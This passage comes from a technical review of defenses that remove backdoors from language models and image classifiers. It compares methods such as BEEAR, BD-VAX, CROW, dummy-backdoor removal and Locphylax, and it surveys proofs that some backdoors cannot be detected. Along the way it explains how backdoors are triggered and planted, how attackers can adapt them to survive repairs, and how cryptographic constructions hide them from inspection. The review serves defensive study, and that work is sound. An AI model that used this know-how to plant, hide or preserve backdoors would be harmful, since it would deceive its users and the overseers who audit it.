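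Xu and colleagues also found a reason to doubt claims that a repair doesn't reduce a model's accuracy. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark, the default settings never lower the learning rate during training. The poisoned models therefore start with lower accuracy than they should have, and further training can raise it enough to hide any loss the defense causes.

### BEEAR: perturbing the inside of a language model

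I-BAU relies on adjusting pixels gradually, which is impossible with words. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead perturbed a language model's internal embeddings. They compared prompts with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that each trigger moved the embeddings in a roughly uniform direction. A single shift δ might therefore imitate a trigger whose wording, length and position the defender doesn't know.

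BEEAR alternates between two steps:

```
inner step, over δ:        loss(model with δ, unwanted answer)
                         − loss(model with δ, wanted answer)

outer step, over weights:  loss(model with δ, wanted answer)
                         + loss(model without δ, ordinary answers)
```

The inner step minimizes one expression to find a shift, δ, that makes the model misbehave, and the outer step minimizes another to train the model to behave well despite the shift. In the experiments, δ was applied to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers.

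The defender has to supply examples of wanted and unwanted behavior. For seven models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, the team used 400 such requests. The wanted answers were the refusals each model gave without the trigger, and the unwanted answer was the word "Sure". In the five models backdoored during supervised fine-tuning, the ASR fell from 83–91% to at most 9.2%. In the two backdoored through poisoned human feedback, it fell from 99.2% and 95.0% to 0.8% and 2.5%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, did not fall.

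Working with embeddings also took much less computing time. For comparison, the team searched for a harmful 12-token string at the end of the prompt and trained the model to resist it. This took more than 20 hours, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. The token search worked when the real trigger had the same length and position, but when the real trigger was at the start, it left an ASR of 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR.

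The eighth model was a version of the code-writing sleeper agent from 2024. With the trigger present, it wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. This is encouraging for this model, but 17 tasks is a small test. A model that still wrote insecure code 10% of the time would have about a one in six chance of writing none on all 17 tasks.

The defender in this test was also unusually well informed. The team took its 1,000 unwanted examples of insecure code from the same dataset it had used to plant the backdoor, but did not reuse any samples. A company facing an unknown attacker would have to collect its own insecure code, which might contain different flaws.

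*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that reran BEEAR on two backdoored models, suggests that the method also needs a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably. Otherwise, the model's refusals are a poor reference for wanted behavior, and the inner step may not find a meaningful direction.

### Pruning, layer consistency and distillation

Some repairs don't simulate a trigger. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the rest of the network. In the CIFAR-10 tests of I-BAU, the attack success rate after fine-pruning was about 90% or more for six of the seven triggers.

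*CROW* (2024) introduced a repair that fine-tunes a language model on clean data, with a penalty that pushes activations in neighboring layers to point in similar directions, since a trigger may disturb this pattern. Kim and colleagues tested CROW on the same six attacks as NEEDLE. On Gemma, CROW lowered the average ASR to 5.0%, but scores on standard tests fell by 14.8% and the rate of harmful answers rose by 19.8 percentage points. On Qwen, the ASR was still 63.3% after the repair.

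*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* offers a possible explanation for such losses. Training that plants a backdoor can also improve the model's general ability through some of the same weights, so a repair that changes those weights may remove both the backdoor and the improvement.

Distillation trains the suspect model to imitate a second model, the teacher. In Neural Attention Distillation, the teacher is a copy of the suspect model that the defender has fine-tuned on clean data, and the suspect model learns to match the teacher's internal activity. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this brought the ASR to about 13% or less for six of the seven triggers, but accuracy fell as low as 43%. On traffic signs, accuracy never exceeded 48%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the method's default random flipping of training images, which can change a sign's meaning.

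*Lethe* (2025) also uses a second model, trained on a small clean dataset, but merges its weights with those of the backdoored language model to dilute the backdoor.

### Finding the backdoor's location by planting others

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) try to locate the parts of a language model that hold the backdoor and reset them. They assume the defender has neither the trigger nor an unpoisoned version of the model. The defender still needs clean instruction data and enough computing power to fine-tune copies of the model.

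Li and Kim began by testing where a backdoor is stored in a language model. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. In a backdoored LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they undid the changes poisoning had made to one type of module at a time. Restoring all the attention modules left the backdoor working, but restoring all the MLPs removed it.

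The backdoor was also stored redundantly. It survived even when the poisoned MLP changes were shuffled between layers. Removing it required restoring the MLPs in at least 12 consecutive layers, or in four to six if the attention modules in those layers were restored too. This suggests that attention amplifies the trigger's signal while the MLPs link it to the target behavior. The redundancy might also explain why removing a few suspicious neurons often fails.

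A defender cannot repeat this experiment without the original model, so the repair method, BD-VAX, uses practice backdoors to estimate which parts matter:

1. Choose a made-up trigger and an unwanted behavior, such as "PurpleWolf" and the reply "You are garbage!"
2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on 500 clean examples together with poisoned versions of them. Fine-tune another copy on the clean examples alone.
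3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. Both copies started with any backdoor already in the model, so it largely cancels out, leaving the changes needed to plant the practice backdoor.
4. Repeat this with different data, triggers and behaviors to make six pairs.
5. Score every MLP channel (a group of weights that computes one internal feature), then reset the highest-scoring ones.
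6. Fine-tune the repaired model on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

If Δ(i, j) is the change to channel j in pair i, the score is

```
score(j) = average over i of |Δ(i, j)|
         + λ · average over pairs i, k of max(0, cos(Δ(i, j), Δ(k, j)))
```

The first term is large if planting backdoors changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. With λ at 0.01, the second term can add at most 0.01.

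As with vaccination, the idea is that exposure to several variants reveals what they have in common. In one test, most of the benefit came from the size of the changes. Using size alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.3%, compared with 77.0% for direction alone and 10.7% for the two combined, though including direction preserved slightly more of the model's ability. Using several practice backdoors mattered more than including direction, as the ASR fell from 40.9% with one pair to 10.7% with six.

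The table gives the average ASR over five attacks when the defender could change all the weights.

| Model and target behavior | Before repair | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, hostile replies | 28.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, hostile replies | 52.4% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, refusals | 82.0% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, refusals | 87.7% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

The averages for hostile replies make the repair look more effective than it was, because some of the backdoors rarely worked even before it. Three of the five had an attack success rate below 14% in the unrepaired 7B model. The refusal backdoors were a harder test, and more than a quarter of those attacks still worked on the larger model after repair.

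Li and Kim also tested a backdoor that inserts a harmless line printing "pwned" into code. BD-VAX lowered its attack success rate from 67.4% to 2.0% in CodeLLaMA 7B and from 76.3% to 3.2% in the 13B model. Because the inserted line is always the same, this backdoor is easier to remove than a tendency to write many kinds of insecure code.

The repair usually preserved general ability, with some exceptions. After one repair, the 7B model scored 17.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 23.0% for a model that had never had the backdoor.

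*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a related method that uses existing pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what backdoors have in common, then suppresses the matching changes in a suspect model. Clean models contain little that matches, and the paper reports that their performance stays about the same.

### Comparisons by other teams

BD-VAX did much worse in the tests by Kim and colleagues. It left an average ASR of 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen, and the results varied widely between attacks. That was still far better than ordinary training on clean examples, and scores on standard benchmarks did not fall.

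The results for code are especially relevant to the coding assistant. When the backdoor inserts a secret key, at least one of NEEDLE's competitors left an ASR of 2.5% or less on Gemma for each trigger. On Qwen, none got the ASR below 74% for one trigger or 33% for the other. So an attack that is easy to remove from one model can be very hard to remove from another of similar size.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared existing repairs with a method in which a defender plants dummy backdoors and then removes them. They tested backdoors that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. Each backdoor had been planted through a small set of weights added to the model, and their pruning method set the smallest half of those weights to zero. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 99 requests.

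| Trigger | Before repair | Pruning | CROW | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 8.1% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 70.7% | 76.8% | 16.2% |

BEEAR lowered the attack success rate the most, but in its best result, helpfulness fell from 5.30 to 1.59 on a ten-point scale. The test counted any answer without a refusal as a successful attack, so a model that refused nearly everything would also have scored well.

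Both teams were promoting their own methods and may not have found the best settings for competing ones. But Li and Kim found that CROW's original results also depended heavily on its settings. CROW trained a small set of added weights at a learning rate of 0.001, at least five times the usual rate. It was much less effective at ordinary rates, and plain fine-tuning at the higher rate also lowered the ASR significantly. Some of CROW's apparent success may therefore come from the high learning rate, as in pirate training.

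### What the defender still has to know

These methods work without the trigger, but most of them need a reasonable guess about the attacker's goal, and an attacker can defeat that guess by choosing a different goal. In BD-VAX's main example, the real backdoor produced "You are stupid!" and the practice backdoors produced similar insults. When Li and Kim took what they had learned from hostile replies and applied it to a backdoor that caused refusals, the attack success rate fell only from 98.8% to 84.3%. Practice backdoors that also caused refusals lowered it to 7.5%.

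Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR has a similar limit. It may not work if the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses and the defender trains only against harmful answers. A defender could repeat either repair for several possible attacker goals, but that would take more computing and might damage the model more.

I-BAU and BEEAR also depend on how a trigger changes the model's input or activations. I-BAU assumes a limit on the size of the pattern, and BEEAR assumes that one shift can imitate the trigger on many prompts. An attacker who controls training can try to break BEEAR's assumption. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes one such attack, EmbedX, which constrains how the trigger shifts the embeddings and is much more resistant to BEEAR. A contractor who only supplies data could not add that constraint, but could use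 a writing style as the trigger. In the Llama tests, more than half of the attacks that did this still worked.

Clean data is easier to get, as long as the company doesn't take it from the poisoned set. If it drew 200 random rows from its 50,000, it would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned rows. Newly written examples would avoid this risk.

A defense that doesn't need the trigger may still need the target class. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) leaves an image classifier's weights unchanged and checks the model's internal features for each incoming image. If the features look unusual, the method replaces them with the average features of clean images outside the target class, so the defender has to know which class that is. The method reduced average ASR to 7.1% across four triggers, but it failed when the attacker adapted the backdoor to evade the check.

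A low ASR is also a poor measure of this repair. In the main tests, every flagged image received the same replacement features and therefore the same label, whatever it showed. The threshold was also set to flag about 10% of clean images. Yu recommends measuring accuracy on the target class separately, in case a repair has lowered the ASR by making the model worse at recognizing that class.

Choosing a repair method's settings can also require the trigger. On Mistral 7B, BD-VAX had to reset some attention heads as well as MLP channels. Resetting two heads left an attack success rate of 53.3% and resetting eight left 8.1%, but a defender without the trigger could not have measured this difference.

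Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this advantage on another pruning method, ANP. Its benchmark version sets the amount of pruning by checking the ASR on test images, and it lowered the accuracy of a model without a working backdoor by 2.5 points. With a rule that never used the ASR, accuracy fell by 6.4 points. BEEAR avoids part of this problem because its stopping rule uses only a helpfulness score, which a defender can measure without knowing the trigger.

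## Does removing a backdoor the defender inserted also remove an unknown one?

BD-VAX inserts practice backdoors to find out which weights to reset. In a simpler method, the defender skips that search, inserts a dummy backdoor with a trigger they chose, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If different backdoors depend on some of the same weights, this training might also weaken the attacker's backdoor.

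The company with the coding assistant could write 200 requests containing the phrase "purple otter ledger", pair them with insecure code, and fine-tune the assistant on them. It would then fine-tune the assistant again on requests with the same phrase, now paired with secure code. Both steps are easy because the company knows this trigger exactly. It would hope that the second step also disables the unknown trigger, "blue heron release".

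### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

To see whether removal spreads like this, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, worked with models that each contained several backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The eight backdoors fell into four classes:

- Language: the model continues the text in French, or in German.
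- Sentiment: it describes something positive, or something negative.
- Fixed sentence: it writes "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- Case: it writes only in capitals, or only in lowercase.

The team used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on 20 batches of 1,024 web text samples. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples, about 205 in total, and kept the text's ordinary continuation. They did this separately for each backdoor and then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of all the others. As a control, they trained a copy of the model in the same way without any triggers.

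In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the control training left the backdoors intact, so any weakening in the other copies came from the triggered examples. Removing either the German backdoor or the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects worked in both directions. Removing the sentiment backdoors suppressed the French one much less, and removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it.

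Removing backdoors from other classes left the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly intact, with an average ASR still close to 100%. They stood out in the other models too. The effect was uneven even between "BOB" and "ALICE". Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviors do, but they did not test this. The result is discouraging for defenders because a fixed sentence is about the simplest target behavior an attacker could choose.

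All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row, but that can't be the whole explanation, because "BOB" and "ALICE" had triggers of the same form and survived. The team also replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing this emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one did little to the emoji one. The two had affected each other only weakly before the trigger was replaced, so the test doesn't settle how much the form of the trigger matters.

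In most of these models, the team planted all the backdoors together, whereas a real defender would add the dummy backdoor later. The Gaperon models are closer to the real situation because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the newly added lowercase backdoor also lowered the attack success rates of the French and German ones.

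Transfer grew stronger with more triggered examples and a higher learning rate. The removal step changed scores on three standard tests by at most about two points. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell more during the training that inserted the backdoors, from 74.7% to 70.0%. The control model scored about the same as the backdoored one, so the loss came from the extra training on web text, not the backdoors. A defender who inserted a dummy backdoor this way would still incur that loss.

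### Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues account for the pattern with a measure they call Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Take a set of texts that contain the French trigger. Removing any backdoor changes how each component of the model (each attention head and each MLP) responds to these texts, and the sizes of the changes form a profile. CASD compares the profile of some other removal, i, with the profile from removing the backdoor in question, b:

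```
shift_i(c) = average distance between component c's activations
             before and after removal i, on texts with trigger b

CASD(i, b) = sum over all components c of | shift_i(c) − shift_b(c) |
```

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05, the CASD between the two removals is 0.10. If removing "BOB" shifts them by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, the CASD between that removal and the French one is 0.85. The German removal changed the model in nearly the same places as the French removal, so it should also suppress the French backdoor.

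The measurements fit this idea. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR averaged between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 means the two always rise together. In the larger Gaperon model it was 0.72. There appeared to be a threshold: the ASR stayed high until the CASD fell far enough, then dropped sharply.

This explanation is weaker than the correlations suggest. Any training that stops the model from switching to French must change its activations on texts with the French trigger, probably in many of the same places as direct removal does. A low CASD could therefore be a result of successful transfer rather than its cause. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that push an attention head equally far in different directions can look identical. For Qwen3-8B, the overall correlation also falls from 0.90 to 0.73 when Euclidean distance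 replaces the cosine distance used in the main results.

A defender can't compute CASD for an unknown backdoor, because that requires the trigger and a copy of the model with that backdoor removed. CASD can still help researchers study which dummy backdoors are worth inserting.

### Dummies that share the attacker's goal

Iwahana and colleagues tested the full defense, with a dummy that has the same goal as the attacker's backdoor. They first checked whether different triggers affect a model in similar ways. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in the model's activations over 50 prompts, much as NEEDLE does to find its backdoor direction:

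```
change(t)          = average of [activation with trigger t − activation without it]
similarity(t1, t2) = cosine of the angle between change(t1) and change(t2)
```

All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, but their triggers were of three types: an inserted word or string, a writing style, and a sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types. In the early layers, it varied and was often much lower.

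The defender first trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and adds ordinary refusals so that the model doesn't become unsafe in general. The defender then trains the model to refuse 200 requests containing "BadMagic".

The team tested this in two settings. In the training-time setting, the defender fine-tunes a model on untrusted data and mixes in the dummy examples, so both backdoors form together. In the post-training setting, the defender receives a finished model and adds the dummy afterwards. The table shows the unknown backdoor's ASR before and after the defender removes the dummy. For the post-training setting, "before" means the model as received.

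| Model | Unknown trigger | Training-time | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Random string | 76.8% → 1.0% | 83.8% → 1.0% |
| | Shakespearean style | 89.9% → 2.0% | 92.9% → 7.1% |
| | Sentence structure | 69.7% → 0% | 77.8% → 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Random string | 81.8% → 2.0% | 84.9% → 1.0% |
| | Shakespearean style | 87.9% → 3.0% | 87.9% → 3.0% |
| | Sentence structure | 70.7% → 1.0% | 74.8% → 1.0% |
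| Mistral, 7 billion | Random string | 80.8% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0% |
| | Shakespearean style | 83.8% → 1.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| | Sentence structure | 51.5% → 0% | 54.6% → 0% |

These results are much better than those of BEEAR or CROW on the same Llama models. The dummy also seems to matter, because fine-tuning Llama on ordinary refusals alone left an ASR of 57.6% for the random string, 87.9% for the style and 24.2% for the sentence structure. Helpfulness scores rose slightly for Llama, but for Mistral in the post-training setting they fell from about 4.6 to about 4.1 on the ten-point scale. Both phases together took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

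The defense also worked in several harder tests. It lowered the ASR of three unknown backdoors in one model to at most 4.0% each, and it worked on Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. It also worked when the dummy's trigger was a biblical style or a sentence structure instead of a word. When the attacker aimed to make Llama answer mathematics problems incorrectly, using a dummy with the same goal raised the model's accuracy on triggered problems from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% without a trigger.

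Each result comes from a single run. The success against the random-string trigger may also be partly due to overlap between the two backdoors. Before the defender inserted the dummy backdoor, its trigger, "BadMagic", already made the Llama model with the random-string backdoor comply with 33.3% of harmful requests, compared with 5.1% without a trigger. The attacker's backdoor apparently responded to other odd strings too, so training against "BadMagic" was partly direct training against the real backdoor. This can't explain much of the success against the style and sentence-structure triggers, because "BadMagic" produced compliance rates of only 9.1% and 5.1% in those Llama models.

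### When the defender guesses the wrong goal

Like BEEAR and BD-VAX, the method assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants. To test how much the method depends on this assumption, the team used a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests.

| Model | ASR before removing the dummy | ASR after |
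|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral | 82.8% | 83.8% |

The removal worked on the dummy, whose ASR fell to 2% or less in every model, so a defender who checked only the dummy would have thought it had completely succeeded.

Iwahana and colleagues suggest inserting several dummy backdoors with different goals and removing them together. The company could insert dummies for insecure code, leaked customer data and a few other goals, but an attacker's backdoor that makes the assistant recommend one vendor's software might still survive.

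### Locphylax

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Backdoor Collapse* that the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's goal. Their method, Locphylax, inserts dummy backdoors that produce a neutral reply, whatever the attacker's backdoor does. In their main example, the attacker's trigger "Current year 2024" made a Qwen2.5 model begin its answers with "Aha". The team added two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", that made it reply "What can I say".

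Lin and colleagues then looked at the model's internal representations of triggered prompts. In the middle layers, prompts with different triggers formed complicated patterns. In the final layer, prompts with the new triggers lay close to those with the attacker's trigger and away from ordinary prompts. They call this backdoor aggregation. The evidence is mainly t-SNE plots, which flatten many dimensions into two and can distort the distances between groups.

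Locphylax has two stages:

```
stage 1:  minimize  loss on clean examples
                  + loss on examples of both dummy backdoors
                  + α · (distance of each dummy example's representation
                         from the centers of both dummy groups)

stage 2:  minimize  loss on clean examples
                  + loss on triggered examples with correct answers
```

The last term in the first stage pulls the dummy backdoors together, in the hope that this also draws in the unknown one. The second stage teaches the model to answer normally when a trigger is present.

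Locphylax lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) for three kinds of trigger (a word, a phrase and a long passage) from at least 95% to 5.9% on Mistral, 2.9% on Llama 3 and 4.4% on Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning on clean examples left the ASR at 41.5%, 90.3% and 89.6%, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 94% to 95%. Locphylax also lowered the ASR to at most 8.3% for backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback or by editing weights directly. It was less effective against a sentence-structure trigger, leaving the ASR at 23.1%.

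The main test was fairly gentle, because the target behavior was putting "Aha" in front of a one-word judgment of a film review. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for Locphylax when the targets were hate speech, misinformation and other harmful outputs. After Locphylax was applied, the attack success rate was still 13.3% on Mistral, 27.1% on Llama and 22.9% on Qwen. This paper, too, promotes a competing method.

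### Why the results disagree

Iwahana and colleagues found that the dummy backdoor must share the attacker's goal, but Locphylax removed backdoors for harmful compliance using a dummy that only made the model output "What can I say". Bouger and colleagues had mixed results. Removing a case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing a backdoor with a different behavior never suppressed those that output fixed sentences.

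The order in which the backdoors enter the model may explain part of this. Lin and colleagues attribute aggregation to "answer overwriting". In their examples, after the first stage, the attacker's trigger makes the model give the dummy backdoor's reply, "What can I say?" The second stage then corrects a reply that all the triggers share. Huang, Puri and colleagues saw something similar in agents, where a second backdoor sometimes made the first one's trigger set off the new action.

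The dummy backdoor can overwrite the attacker's only if the attacker's is already in the model. In the experiment with mismatched goals, both backdoors were learned in the same training run, so the dummy had nothing to overwrite. Nobody has reported the follow-up experiment, which would use Iwahana and colleagues' procedure to add a mismatched dummy to a finished model.

Lin and colleagues also disabled individual attention heads in Qwen2.5 before and after the first stage. Before this stage, the most important heads for the attacker's trigger were in layer 18, and disabling one lowered the ASR by about 40% on average. After it, they were in layer 4, where the dummies' most important heads were, and disabling one had an average effect of about 94%. This fits a takeover better than the backdoors having shared a mechanism all along. It also suggests that Locphylax may only suppress a backdoor,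 much as pirate training did by replacing the backdoor's output. None of the teams trained their repaired models further to see whether the backdoors would return.

The results for fixed sentences conflict less than they seem to with the survival of "BOB" and "ALICE". Iwahana and colleagues lowered the attack success rate of a "You are stupid" backdoor in Mistral from at least 96% to at most 3%, but the dummy backdoor in that test produced the same phrase. The backdoors removed in the "BOB" and "ALICE" tests behaved differently from the ones that survived.

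### Shared mechanism or similar outputs?

If many backdoors depend on a shared internal mechanism, removing a dummy backdoor with almost any goal might also remove the unknown one. But the similar activations have a simpler explanation. A model about to give similar answers will have similar activations in its later layers, whatever triggered those answers. Two triggers that both turn refusals into harmful answers would then look alike even if the model had learned each separately.

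Several findings support the simpler explanation. The similarities that Iwahana and colleagues measured were strongest from the middle layers onward, and aggregation in Locphylax appeared only in the final layer. Lin and colleagues write that the triggers cluster because they now produce similar responses.

Work on the Gaperon models shows that a backdoor can reuse components that the model already uses to produce ordinary output. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads that mattered most to the French and German triggers with the ten that mattered most to writing normally in those languages. The reported overlaps correspond to three to six shared heads, while chance would give almost none. The models detected the trigger much earlier, within the first quarter of their layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a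 Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces this step to many heads across layers 3 to 7.

In this account, a backdoor has an early part that recognizes its trigger and a later part that the model also uses for any other input leading to the same kind of output. That would explain why the attacker's goal matters more than the form of the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues caution that harmful backdoors may not work the same way.

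Iwahana and colleagues tried to rule out the simpler explanation in two ways. They first looked for prompts on which the dummy and the unknown trigger produced clearly different answers. Activation changes remained similar on these prompts, but only 4 of 99 qualified. In their example, one answer described a spam program and the other gave code for it. Both answers comply with the request, which could still explain the similar activations.

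Their other test is more convincing. They searched for a string of characters that makes the model comply without a backdoor, then selected 16 prompts on which this string and both triggers produced nearly the same answer. The two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the string, so similar answers don't explain all of the resemblance. The rest might come from a general backdoor mechanism, or from the two backdoors having formed in the same training run on the same kind of data.

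*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that different backdoors share internal features. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find which features changed most in backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B. Five were among the most changed in at least two of three very different backdoors. The researchers then suppressed each of the five in models with other backdoors, which had not been used to select the features. Suppressing one feature lowered the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, of a backdoor for dangerous medical advice by 79%, and of one that caused refusals by 44%.

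No single feature worked on every backdoor. The one that completely stopped the refusals had no effect on that sentiment backdoor, and the best reduction for a sentiment backdoor planted by editing weights was 42%. Backdoors with different goals seem to overlap partly but not to share a single controlling mechanism.

The inserted data may not need to be a backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues taught poisoned models a set of ordinary science questions, then made them unlearn those questions while continuing to train on clean data. The attack success rate fell from at least 93% to about 1%. They did not compare this with clean training alone, so it is unclear how much the unlearning contributed. If the result holds up, learning and then unlearning something may disturb backdoors for reasons that have little to do with a mechanism shared by the inserted and unknown backdoors.

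### Attackers who expect a dummy

An attacker who knows about this defense could evade it by choosing a goal the defender doesn't expect. Making the model output a fixed sentence might also work, as long as the defender's dummy backdoors do something else.

An attacker who controls the whole of training could rehearse this defense by inserting a dummy backdoor, removing it, and strengthening whatever remains of the real one. Zhan and colleagues' attacker prepared a backdoor in a similar way to survive later fine-tuning. Bouger and colleagues note that an attacker could also design a backdoor whose removal requires activation shifts very different from those that remove common backdoors.

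Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker of this kind. They expect one to struggle because, with a downloaded model, the defender adds the dummy only after the attacker has delivered the model. This may offer less protection than it appears to, because the form of the dummy's trigger hardly mattered in their experiments, so an attacker could practice against almost any dummy with the same goal.

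Lin and colleagues describe one of their tests as adaptive, but the attack was not designed to resist dummy backdoors. The backdoored model wrote a refusal before giving the harmful answer, in case the defense worked only on the opening words. After Locphylax, the attack success rate was zero on both models tested, but the test used only 26 prompts, too few to rule out a backdoor that still works occasionally. Two older defenses also reached zero on Qwen.

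*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a more demanding test for its image-classifier defense. The defense relies on models learning poisoned images faster than clean ones, so the attacker in the test optimizes the poison to be learned slowly. An equivalent test of a dummy defense would use a language-model backdoor trained to make its activation changes differ from those of a dummy with the same goal. None of the teams working on dummies has tried this.

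## What do theoretical results guarantee or rule out?

An experiment can show that a repair worked against the attacks tested, but future attackers may use different ones. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Its main weakness is that those assumptions usually describe much simpler models than the ones people use.

### Backdoors that no test can find

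In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The weaker version of this definition gives the algorithm only query access, meaning it can submit inputs and read the outputs. The stronger version gives it full access, so it can also inspect the weights.

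The query-access result applies to every classifier. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a circuit that treats one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the classifier's answer. Triggering the backdoor without the key would require forging a signature, so the bank's tests will not set it off.

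This undermines trigger inversion, because even with access to the weights, no efficient search can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. But the construction doesn't hide the signature-checking circuit, so a bank that studied the weights might notice it and reject the classifier without finding a trigger.

The full-access result is much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training sets only the output weights. The company runs the normal algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to any input then flips the classifier's answer. In one version, distinguishing these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a lattice problem of the kind that underlies post-quantum encryption. The bank could block this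 attack by supplying the random numbers itself.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extended full-access undetectability to language models, which have many layers that all change during training. It used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical. The 2024 result also requires honest models to be obfuscated, so it does not apply to someone who downloads ordinary weights.

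*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor in a deep network can be undetectable even to a defender with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. It also covers a different type of backdoor, which lets the attacker find very different inputs to which the model gives nearly the same output. An attacker could use this to get an input past a filter, but it does not make the model switch to a chosen behavior. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as damaging as those the key provides.

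Proving that a backdoored network is indistinguishable from a clean one requires a mathematical description of clean networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls this an open problem for trained weights. The paper plants backdoors in modern image classifiers but only conjectures that they are undetectable with full access to the model.

All of these results assume an attacker who controls training. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data alone would probably leave traces that statistical defenses can find, so the results don't cover the contractor who only supplied 250 rows to the coding assistant. A stranger who uploads finished weights is closer to the attacker they assume. The results rule out a scanner guaranteed to work on every model, but practical scanners may still catch most of the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

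### A network that fine-tuning cannot change

The 2022 paper also shows that any neural network can be converted into a slightly larger one that gives the same output on every input and has a gradient of exactly zero for every loss function. Gradient descent moves weights in proportion to the gradient, so it never changes this network, whatever the training data.

The conversion builds error correction into the weights, so that changing any one of them has no effect on the output. A toy version stores three copies of a weight w and uses their median:

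```
median(w, w, w)     = w
median(w + ε, w, w) = w
```

The gradient measures what happens when each copy changes on its own, and here nothing happens.

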